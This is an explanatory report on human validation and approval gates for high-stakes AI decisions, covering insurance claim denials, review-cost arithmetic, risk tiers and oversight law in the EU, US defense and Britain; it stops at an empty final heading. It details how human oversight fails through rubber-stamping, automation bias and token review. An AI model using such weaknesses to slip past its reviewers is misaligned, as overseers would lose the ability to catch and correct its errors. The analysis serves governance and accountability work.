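# Human approval and validation gates for high-stakes AI decisions

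## What validation and approval gates are

Validation and approval gates are checks that an artificial intelligence (AI) system must pass before it goes into use, or that one of its decisions must pass before it takes effect. Organisations use them where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, such as in paying medical claims, renewing prescriptions or letting software change a company's records.

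A release gate is a check that a version of an AI system must pass before it may make real decisions. A decision gate is a check that a single decision or action must pass before it takes effect. For example, a health insurer's system might refuse to pay for two more weeks of nursing care after a broken hip. At the release gate, the insurer could have tested the system on past requests, noticed that it ends care too early for patients who live alone, and kept it out of use. At the decision gate, a doctor at the insurer could have read the file and overruled the system before the refusal reached the patient.

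A lawsuit in Minnesota concerns both. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of the industry, it began with Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who fractured a leg and an ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. The complaint alleges that it stopped because a program called nH Predict had projected that he needed no more. The program compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care they should need. In the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that the company improperly delegates its review of claims to this tool. The company denies that nH Predict decides what it pays for, and the court has not yet ruled on this.

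The surviving contract claim depends on a promised decision gate, because the policy documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would make claim decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to disclose who developed and approved nH Predict, who sits on its internal AI Review Board, and what the board wrote about the tool. This is evidence about a release gate. The plaintiffs also wanted the names of everyone involved in issuing the notices that end payment, which is evidence about the decision gate. UnitedHealth had identified only the people who handled the named plaintiffs' cases, and the court found that insufficient.

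### Versions, validation and sign-off

Approval at a release gate applies to one version of a system, meaning the exact combination of model, instructions, thresholds, data sources and connected tools that the testers examined. If the insurer swaps in a newer model, rewrites the instructions or connects a different records database, it has a new version, and the old test results no longer apply. Circumstances can also change while the version stays the same. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that a tool can underperform because its training data lag behind changes in what the insurer agrees to pay for.

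In validation, competent people who are independent of the developers test whether a version of a system does its intended job and where it fails. Finding the failures matters as much as confirming that the system works, because a good overall result can hide a group of patients for whom it does badly. In *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025), Michael Humphreys, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, summarised a survey of 93 health insurers by regulators from 16 US states. Of these insurers, 64 said they document the validation of their models and 20 said they do not. A regulator cannot tell from a yes alone whether the testers were independent, or whether a bad result would have kept the model out of use. The number of tools is another obstacle. Mello and colleagues mention one large insurer with 1,000 AI tools and consider meaningful oversight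 of so many unrealistic.

Each gate needs sign-off, which is a recorded approval by a named person who has the authority to refuse and who answers for the result. That person approves a version at the release gate and a single decision at the decision gate. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that whoever signs off needs the evidence, time and powers to act. Dan Leiva, who advises executives on AI, says in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that the person must also be able to say something is wrong without being penalized.

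According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built nH Predict set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the program's projection, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is accurate, the threat of discipline left those employees little real authority to refuse, and their approval would not count as sign-off.

Many systems also supply a confidence score, which estimates how likely an output is to be correct. A score of 0.9 on a refusal is supposed to mean a 90% chance that the refusal is right. Calibration is how closely the scores match results. If a system is well calibrated, about 90% of the outputs it scores 0.9 are correct. Discrimination is a separate property, and measures how well the scores rank correct outputs above incorrect ones. A confidence score is itself an output of the version, so it needs validation too, and no one is accountable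 for it in the way a person is accountable for a signature.

### Three forms of human involvement

People can enter the process at different moments. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews the software that surrounds AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps with the help of other software. It describes three common arrangements for human involvement.

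- Approval before effect: the system proposes, and nothing happens until a person agrees.
- Review afterwards: the system acts, and a person inspects the result later.
- Escalation: the system acts alone in ordinary cases and stops for a person when it meets a warning sign, such as sensitive data, an irreversible step or a confidence score below a set threshold.

Only approval before effect puts a person at the decision gate every time. Escalation puts one there for selected cases. The share of decisions that pass the threshold and take effect without review is the system's coverage. (Insurers use the same word for what a policy pays for, which is a different matter.)

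Reviewing a decision afterwards suits mistakes that can still be repaired. An insurer can pay a refused claim late, but it can't give a patient back a month of missed rehabilitation. Appeals are a form of later review, and they happen only if the patient asks for them. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that in 2023 the private plans in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, refused 3.2 million requests. People as well as software made those decisions. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals. This suggests that many wrong refusals stood because nobody challenged them, though the success rate doesn't show what share of all refusals were wrong, since patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

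Companies tend to use vaguer terms. "Human-in-the-loop" usually means that a person approves a decision before it takes effect, and "human-on-the-loop" means that people supervise and step in when needed. TechTarget found both at Cognizant, an IT services company. People there sign off on transactions that raise legal, regulatory or ethical questions, while other agents work alone until a transaction is flagged for a person, sometimes by another agent. Fern Halper, an industry analyst, complained in the same article that many organisations use "human-in-the-loop" as a reassuring phrase without settling what the human does. Anyone judging such an arrangement should find out which decisions wait for a person's approval and what that person reads before giving it.

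Insurers describe much of their own practice as escalation, which is common in prior authorization, where the insurer decides before treatment whether the plan will pay. TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* reports that UnitedHealth's chief financial officer said AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. Stacie Sutter, of a firm that handles billing for hospitals and doctors, called such statements technically true. The software approves the simple requests and sends the rest to clinicians, so it selects which patients face a possible refusal. Humphreys's figures fit that account. For individual policies, 52 insurers listed approving prior authorizations as a use of AI and 9 listed denying them, though the counts appear to include companies only exploring the idea.

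Mello and colleagues favour this division of labour because insurers approve most requests anyway, and automation would spare those patients a delay. They want insurers to attest that AI handles only the straightforward approvals, and that a medical professional assesses the harder requests without an AI summary that recommends refusal. Escalation misses errors that trigger no warning sign, so an insurer that relies on it also needs to review a random sample of the decisions that were not escalated.

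### An invented insurer

This example uses an invented insurer, with invented figures that keep the arithmetic easy. The insurer's system decides 10,000 requests a month and gets 4% of them wrong. Reviewers find and correct 60% of those errors, which is their catch rate. They also change 1% of the system's correct decisions to wrong ones, which is their false override rate.

| Quantity | Figure | What it comes to in a month |
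|---|---|---|
| Requests decided by the system | 10,000 a month | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 4% | 400 wrong decisions |
| Cost of a wrong decision | $2,000 | $800,000 if nobody reviews |
| Time for one review | 6 minutes | 1,000 hours if people review everything |
| Cost of one review | $10 | $100,000 if people review everything |
| Cost of the wait for one review | $5 | $50,000 if people review everything |
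| Catch rate | 60% | 240 errors corrected, 160 missed |
| False override rate | 1% | 96 correct decisions turned into wrong ones |

Full review therefore leaves 256 wrong decisions a month, made up of 160 that reviewers miss and 96 that they create. That is 144 fewer than with no review. Full review costs $150,000 and takes the working hours of six or seven full-time staff.

The example simplifies how a real insurer works. In it, every error costs $2,000, whether it is a wrongful refusal, a wrongful approval or a mistake introduced by a reviewer, and no matter who bears the loss. Reviewers in the example are equally good on every file and at any time of day. Real reviewers also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. The 60% is a reminder that human reviewers do not stop every error.

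### Why neither gate replaces the other

Suppose the hypothetical insurer has validated its version thoroughly and knows that 96% of its decisions are right. If it makes 10,000 decisions a month, it can expect about 400 to be wrong, but a patient who receives a refusal can't tell from that rate whether it is one of them. The refusal might be wrong because the file lacks a page, or because few people in the test data had the patient's illness.

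CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, drew this line for private Medicare plans. In CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), the agency allows a plan to use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but the prediction alone cannot end payment. The plan must first reassess that patient's condition. An algorithm that decides from a larger data set instead of the person's own history, doctor's recommendations or clinical notes would break the rules. In the same memo CMS told plans to make sure, before they adopt a tool, that it does not introduce or worsen bias. So the agency expects a check on the tool and a look at the patient, and a plan cannot offer one in place of the other. (What the law demands elsewhere is a longer story; KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes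 state laws in the US under which only a licensed professional may issue a refusal.)

Test results can also mislead about the average itself, because the cases a system handles in use may differ from those in the test (distribution shift). Li and colleagues cite experiments in which models that scored about equally well on validation data behaved differently under simulated conditions of real use. A release gate based only on the validation scores would have passed all of them.

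Even careful reviewers could not make the release gate unnecessary. Suppose the invented insurer installs an untested update that doubles the error rate to 8%. The system now makes 800 errors a month, and the same reviewers miss 320 of them. They also wrongly change 92 of the 9,200 correct decisions. That leaves 412 wrong decisions, more than the 400 that the older version makes without review.

Reviewers are also badly placed to see patterns. If a version cuts care short for patients who live alone, each refusal may look defensible by itself. The fault recurs in every similar case but becomes visible only when someone compares hundreds of them. The stakes can be very large. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that members of Cigna's health plans have asked a California court to recognise a class of 3 million people over insurance claims they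 say an automated tool unlawfully denied.

Reviewers also can't detect some errors from the output alone. Li and colleagues give the example of an invented reference in a bibliography, which can look identical to a real one until someone searches the literature. Similarly, an insurer's reviewer who reads only the system's summary can't tell if it leaves out a doctor's note. The reviewer needs the medical record, and validation can show beforehand which kinds of notes the summaries tend to omit.

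Staged deployment combines validation and approval gates. The organisation gives a version of the system authority gradually, often starting with a silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases but its outputs affect nobody. Next, the system might make proposals that people approve, and later decide a limited class of requests alone. Before each step, the organisation sets a promotion criterion, a result the system must reach to get more authority. Reviewers' corrections are an obvious source of evidence on whether the system meets the criterion, but they need careful interpretation. At the invented insurer, the system would make 400 errors a month, while reviewers would change 336 decisions, 96 of them wrongly.

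## Choosing which decisions must wait for a person

Full review at the invented insurer takes 1,000 hours a month, and reviewers spend most of that time on decisions that were already right. An organisation that can't staff full review, or whose reviewers would have to rush, must choose which decisions wait for a person. It should choose by kind of decision, because one system usually makes several kinds. The insurer's system approves scans, refuses scans, ends payment for nursing care and asks doctors for missing pages, and a mistake in each has different consequences. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) takes the same approach to software security, where a testing tool might attack an isolated copy of a system freely but need permission to attack the live one.

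### Grading each kind of decision

The organisation starts by listing every kind of decision the system can make, with approvals and refusals as separate entries. It then grades each entry on six criteria. Here are two of the insurer's decisions:

| Criterion | Approving a routine knee scan | Ending payment for nursing care |
|---|---|---|
| Severity: how bad is a mistake? | The insurer pays for a scan nobody needed | A patient goes home too weak to manage |
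| Reversibility: can anyone undo it? | The money is gone, but the sum is small | Late payment doesn't restore missed rehabilitation |
| Time: how long can the decision wait? | Days | Days, if the review starts before payment runs out |
| Contestability: can the affected person challenge it in time? | The patient has no reason to | The patient can appeal, but few do |
| Novelty: did testing cover such cases? | Yes, thousands of them | Only partly, since patients' illnesses and homes differ |
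| Repetition: would one fault recur in many cases? | Yes, at a small cost each time | Yes, with serious harm each time |

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion, because an error that someone can undo is only a setback. Some actions are harder to undo than they look. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, points out that a change becomes hard to reverse once it creates obligations to others, such as through a contract or a sale.

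Contestability depends on whether people appeal in practice. Few Medicare patients appeal a refusal, so an insurer should not treat an appeal form as a strong safeguard.

It would be safer to grade an unfamiliar kind of case as high risk until someone has tested it, but one official method could give it a low score. Canadian federal departments must answer 65 risk questions before they automate an administrative decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* tells them to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know, so a department that knows little about its system can end up with a low score.

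Time and repetition mainly affect what form the check should take. If a decision can't wait long enough for a competent person to review it, the organisation must either let the system act within limits that a person set beforehand or leave the task to people. Repetition is a reason to review samples and compare cases. If a fault affects 1% of decisions, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example. If reviewers recognise the fault only 60% of the time, they need a sample of about 500 to have the same chance of catching one.

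The organisation should not average the grades. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), an AI agent counts as low risk only if it gets the lowest score on every dimension. The Canadian questionnaire adds up points. Its questions about impact carry 52 of the 169 available points, so a system that got the worst possible answer on all of them and no points elsewhere would score 31%, which is Level II of four. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, a Level II system could decide without direct human involvement. A real system would get points elsewhere too, but its total can still be low when one risk is severe and the others are mild.

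Dayos, a software company that IMDA describes, used a shorter list for its own IT support. It scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went to an AI agent that acted without an engineer. Another 30% needed an engineer's approval, and the agent didn't handle the remaining 10%, which included security changes.

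### When review pays for itself

Grading identifies the dangerous decisions, but a person's approval is worth having only if it prevents more loss than it causes. Suppose the system is wrong with probability p, and a wrong decision causes a loss L. With a catch rate of d, reviewers prevent an average loss of p·d·L per case. With a false override rate of f, they also add an average loss of (1 − p)·f·L. Each review also costs c in staff time and w in waiting. The net gain per case is:

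**p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·L − c − w**

The invented insurer has an error rate of 4%, a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 1%. The table compares its usual loss of $2,000 with a loss of $100, which might be realistic for a claim for crutches.

| Per case | Loss of $2,000 | Loss of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented by catching errors | $48.00 | $2.40 |
| Loss from spoiling correct decisions | −$19.20 | −$0.96 |
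| Cost of review | −$10.00 | −$10.00 |
| Cost of waiting | −$5.00 | −$5.00 |
| **Net gain** | **$13.80** | **−$13.56** |

With the larger loss, review gains $138,000 a month over 10,000 requests. With the smaller one, even perfect reviewers would lose money, because reviewing a case costs $15 and errors on the small claims cost an average of $4 per case.

Changing one figure at a time shows how secure the first result is. At a loss of $2,000, review is no longer worth its cost if the catch rate falls below about 43%, the system's error rate falls below about 2.9%, or the cost of waiting rises above $18.80. When the error rate is below about 1.6%, these reviewers create more errors than they remove, so review would do harm even if free and instant. Higher stakes increase the harm, because L multiplies the errors that reviewers add as well as those they catch.

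*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Review is worthwhile when the probability that an output is correct is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the error rate that remains after review, c is the cost of review and L is the loss from an error. One confidence threshold therefore can't suit every decision, because losses, review costs and reviewers' skill vary.

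The result also depends on whose losses go into the formula. A wrongful refusal harms the patient but saves the insurer money. An insurer that counted only its own losses would have little reason to review refusals, so L and w should include what the affected people lose.

### What a review costs

Published figures for staff time are close to the six minutes in the example. Court staff typically spend about four minutes on a default judgment, a ruling against a defendant who never responded, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) describes a US state where experienced caseworkers took under five minutes to check the income figures in a food-benefit case before payment. A broader check took about 7.5 minutes. At the $40 an hour that Chohlas-Wood assumes for wages and benefits, the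 narrow check costs up to $3.33 and the broad one about $5.

Costs also depend on how much searching the reviewer has to do. Chohlas-Wood used federal records of payment errors to simulate two ways of directing reviewers. In one, reviewers searched for mistakes in cases that a statistical model had flagged as risky. In the other, they also had an AI tool that identified specific discrepancies. Both methods brought 25 jurisdictions below the error rate at which they would owe the federal government a share of benefit costs, but the method without the AI tool typically cost about seven times as much.

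That gap depends partly on the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer takes five minutes to check a flag and fixes 80% of the real errors flagged, but takes ten minutes to search one part of a case and has only a 50% chance of fixing the errors there. Those figures aren't based on any agency's results. The simulation also models errors in ordinary casework rather than an AI system's decisions, and it leaves out delays to applicants. Chohlas-Wood warns that review could slow approvals or burden families with requests for documents. For a household waiting for food, w could be the largest cost in the formula.

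Human review can cost more than running the AI. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* puts human oversight at 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, and model usage fees at 20% to 25%. A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

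Using a better AI model may reduce errors more cheaply than adding reviewers. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) compared a stronger model working alone with a weaker one whose drafts were reviewed by a second model. Neither let an error through in 20 sets of documents, but the reviewed drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. Because the reviewers were AI models, the result doesn't show what human reviewers would have added, but it suggests that an organisation should check the price of a better model before hiring reviewers.

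### Where the formula misleads

**Rare catastrophes.** The formula uses the same loss, L, for missed errors and false overrides, which can give absurd results when one mistake costs far more than the other. Suppose a bank's system might wrongly release a $10 million payment, while a reviewer who stops a good payment costs the bank only $50. The bank needs a separate loss for each mistake. With the insurer's review costs, catch rate and false override rate, review is then worth its cost if the system makes this error more than about once in 390,000 payments.

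No ordinary test can establish whether the error rate is that low. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* calculates that showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 2,995 independent cases without an error. By the same calculation, the bank would need about 1.2 million error-free payments. Until the bank has that evidence, it can't use the formula to justify removing the approval.

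**Irreversible harm.** A death or a wrongful imprisonment has no agreed price, and any figure for L would hide a moral judgment. An organisation can instead set a maximum rate for such errors and refuse to exceed it for the sake of savings elsewhere. The same work on financial documents proposes limits of this kind, applied to the upper end of the statistical range for the error rate rather than to the observed rate. If no arrangement meets the limit, the system may not act alone.

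**Correlated errors.** Reviewers may struggle with the same cases as the system, so they may catch far fewer of its errors than of the errors testers plant in ordinary files. Ghanem proposes measuring the ratio of the miss rate on the system's own errors to the miss rate on planted ones. If the insurer's reviewers miss 40% of planted errors but 70% of the system's own, the ratio is 1.75, the real catch rate is 30% rather than 60%, and review loses $10.20 per case instead of gaining $13.80. Ghanem suspects that the ratio rises when reviewers see the machine's answer before forming their own, though no one has yet tested this directly.

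Averages also mislead when reviewers catch a larger share of the cheap errors than of the expensive ones. Suppose 300 of the insurer's 400 monthly errors cost $1,000 each and the other 100 cost $5,000 each. The average is still $2,000. If reviewers catch 225 of the cheap errors and 15 of the expensive ones, the catch rate is still 60%. But they prevent losses of $300,000 rather than $480,000, and review costs $42,000 a month more than it saves.

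Some people hold that certain decisions belong to a person whatever the error rates are. Li and colleagues' taxonomy has a tier for decisions such as medical sign-off, court rulings and the release of safety-critical engineering, which they think should have a final human signature if the governing rules require someone to be answerable. One can also argue for human judgment without relying on existing rules. Someone who stands to lose their liberty or their home may be owed a human judge who can listen, change their mind and explain the result, and the formula doesn't account for that.

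Accuracy still matters to the person being judged, and a human judge who is wrong more often than a machine treats people unjustly. The argument for a human judge is also weak if the judge barely reads the file, because the judge then signs the decision without hearing the defendant. An organisation that relies on this argument should allow enough time for a proper hearing.

### Reviewing everything, some things or nothing

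The argument for having a person review every decision starts with uncertainty about which ones are risky. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that automated systems often can't judge their own limits and may not hand over a case even when they detect high uncertainty. Reviewing every decision avoids relying on the system to recognise its own mistakes. It also happens before any harm occurs and gives the organisation a record of errors across all kinds of cases. This makes it attractive for a new version of a system or for a small number of serious decisions.

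Review works less well at high volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that the number of outputs multiplied by the time a proper review takes can't exceed the reviewers' available time. It cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners whose promotions left them less time per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. If the insurer's requests doubled with no added staff, each review would have to shrink to three minutes. The cost of a review would fall to $5, but if the catch rate fell to 35%, the insurer would lose $1.20 per case by reviewing.

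Tiers let reviewers spend their time where it prevents the most loss. Suppose 2,000 of the insurer's 10,000 requests have an error rate of 14% and the other 8,000 have a rate of 1.5%, so the average is still 4%. Reviewing only the risky group gains $271,600 a month, almost twice as much as reviewing everything, and takes 200 hours instead of 1,000. Reviewing the safer group loses $16.70 per case.

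*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that if an organisation ranks cases by how much each review is expected to save, every extra review is worth no more than the one before, and the organisation should stop when the expected saving reaches zero. The proof assumes accurate error estimates for each case, which are hard to get.

Official guidance also favours tiers. A checklist from the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), calls for oversight in proportion to risk and accepts lighter checks for lower-risk uses. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, a cloud provider's advice on approving changes to AI agents, warns that requiring sign-off for every change creates bottlenecks and encourages staff to bypass the process. But with tiers, a risky case in the wrong tier gets no reviewer unless a random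 sample includes it.

The case for removing review is strongest where reviewers add errors or delay causes harm. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. That average can't show whether a reviewer would help in a particular case, but it means an organisation can't assume one will. Delay can also be deadly. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, so an emergency braking system that waited for the driver's approval would be useless.

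For such decisions, a person can set the limits in advance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives the example of software that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds, but only under preset rules. It also argues that a system with a well-tested way of stopping safely may be less dangerous than one that relies on an inattentive human supervisor. Ghanem predicts that, at high volume, checking samples of tightly limited actions will catch more errors than approving each action. This is still a hypothesis, and checking samples afterwards can't prevent the first harm.

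An approval step may still be useful when reviewers rarely make corrections. Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that a bank may need to keep such a step for audit or accountability, but should be able to explain which risk it controls. The bank can use the formula to work out what it pays for that accountability, but not what the accountability is worth.

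### Six decisions placed in tiers

In the table's lowest tier ("acts alone"), a person reviews samples of the system's decisions afterwards. In the second ("stops at warning signs"), the system escalates to a person when warning signs appear. In the third ("always waits for approval"), a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. In the highest tier, a person makes the decision and the system only supplies information. These placements are judgments based on the six criteria, and the law may require more.

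| Decision | Tier | Reasons | What would change the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting an employee's password (IT support) | Acts alone | The harm is small, the employee notices a mistake quickly, and IT staff can undo it | An administrator's account should need approval, because an impostor could do great damage with it |
| Blocking a suspicious card payment (banking) | Acts alone | The decision takes milliseconds, and the customer can confirm the payment and try again | Closing the customer's account should need approval, since it does more harm and can wait |
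| Disconnecting a company server during a suspected attack (cybersecurity) | Acts alone | Delay helps the attacker, and the company has tested a way to restore the server automatically | Without tested restoration, the action should wait for approval |
| Setting a household's food benefit (public benefits) | Stops at warning signs | The volume is high and the agency can correct most errors later, though a family may go short meanwhile | A refusal or a large cut should always wait for approval |
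| Ending payment for nursing care (health insurance) | Always waits for approval | A mistake can do lasting harm, few patients appeal, and there is time to read the file | If payment continued during an appeal, mistakes would be easier to repair and a lower tier might be enough |
| Entering a default judgment for a debt (courts) | A person decides | The defendant may lose wages or savings, has not been heard, and has a strong claim to an answerable judge | A low error rate alone would not change it, though software could check the documents |

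## Where the law requires a person to decide, and who answers for the decision

The law limits how an organisation may sort its decisions into tiers. The EU's AI Act requires that someone be able to monitor a high-risk system and stop it, while US policy on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to approve the weapon itself. European data protection law restricts decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and California and Arizona allow only a medical professional to deny care.

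### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has oversight rules for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess borrowers. It divides the work between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, lists what the people overseeing a system must be able to do:

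- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

These are powers to intervene, and the Article does not specify how often anyone must use them. A system that assesses borrowers could decide alone and still comply with Article 14, as long as a trained person can follow its work and reverse its decisions. The Article has no general rule requiring approval before every decision. However, oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so one could argue that a very dangerous system needs such approval.

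For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a database, the Act does require a decision gate. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule exists because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person, according to a passage of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. If each checker caught 60% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, two checkers would miss 16%, compared with 40% for one. The real gain would be smaller, because two people looking at the same blurred image will probably share some mistakes. Police, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of these systems, are exempt where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate.

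Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. If it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight, which isn't enough. A record of when overseers overruled the system, and what happened next, would be better evidence of their authority.

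The same article recommends an approved note explaining why a system is or isn't high-risk. A health insurer would need one because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing health insurance and deciding who may receive public healthcare, but doesn't mention a private insurer's decisions on claims.

Regulators still have to decide how to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that an override button exists, but only an experiment can measure how often overseers press it when they should. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum for that rate.

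None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the date for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A stand-alone system on the market before 2 December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that installs a system in 2027 therefore has a reason to leave it unchanged, even if a newer version would make fewer mistakes.

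### Senior approval of autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries must give each approval, but for the second, the under secretary responsible for acquisition replaces the one responsible for research. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ enough to put it outside what the officials approved.

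The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this judgment can concern how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control of it. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships by shooting at incoming missiles. Speed matters for these systems, and their targets are objects rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, and Congress must now be told of any waiver.

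Outsiders can't tell how well this gate works. Before the 2023 revision, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. After the revision, the department declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A lack of reviews could mean that the military built no such weapons, or that it fitted its projects into the exemptions.

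CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a think tank analysis, explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, so anyone relying on the 2023 text needs to check whether a revision has replaced it. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the danger of a rushed update and asked how the department would manage the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. Senators Coons and Reed (2026), in the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, proposed putting requirements for reviewing autonomous weapons into federal law, which would prevent the department from rewriting them by itself.

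The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it doesn't cover software that recommends targets to people. CSIS argues that the whole chain, from detecting a target to attacking it, should be treated as a weapon system. The issue has become more pressing since the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new text describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

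### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that includes safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

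An organisation could try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person at the end and calling the decision human. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 rule out the crudest version of this, in which the person's involvement is only a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make,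 carry out or end a contract.

The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation that only the credit agency could give, while the agency would owe none. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refused loan almost every time. The ruling did not ban credit scores, but left the German court to decide whether national law validly authorised them.

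The Court of Justice set no percentage threshold for when a decision draws strongly on a score. An organisation that wants to show that its staff make the decisions should record how often they depart from the score. A high rate of agreement is ambiguous by itself, because careful reviewers would also usually agree with an accurate score. It matters more whether staff read other evidence and whether that evidence ever changed the outcome. If a lender's staff see only the score, they have no basis for reaching a different answer.

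Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, an organisation can make significant decisions automatically on most legal grounds. It must tell the people affected, let them respond, and have a person review the decision if they ask. For ordinary data, the law has moved from a general restriction towards review after the decision, which helps only people who know they can ask for it and do so. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including health records, so a health insurer has much less freedom than a shop offering credit.

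The British Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. Until they do, an organisation has to make its own case that its reviewers do more than confirm the automated result.

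### Refusing medical care in California and Arizona

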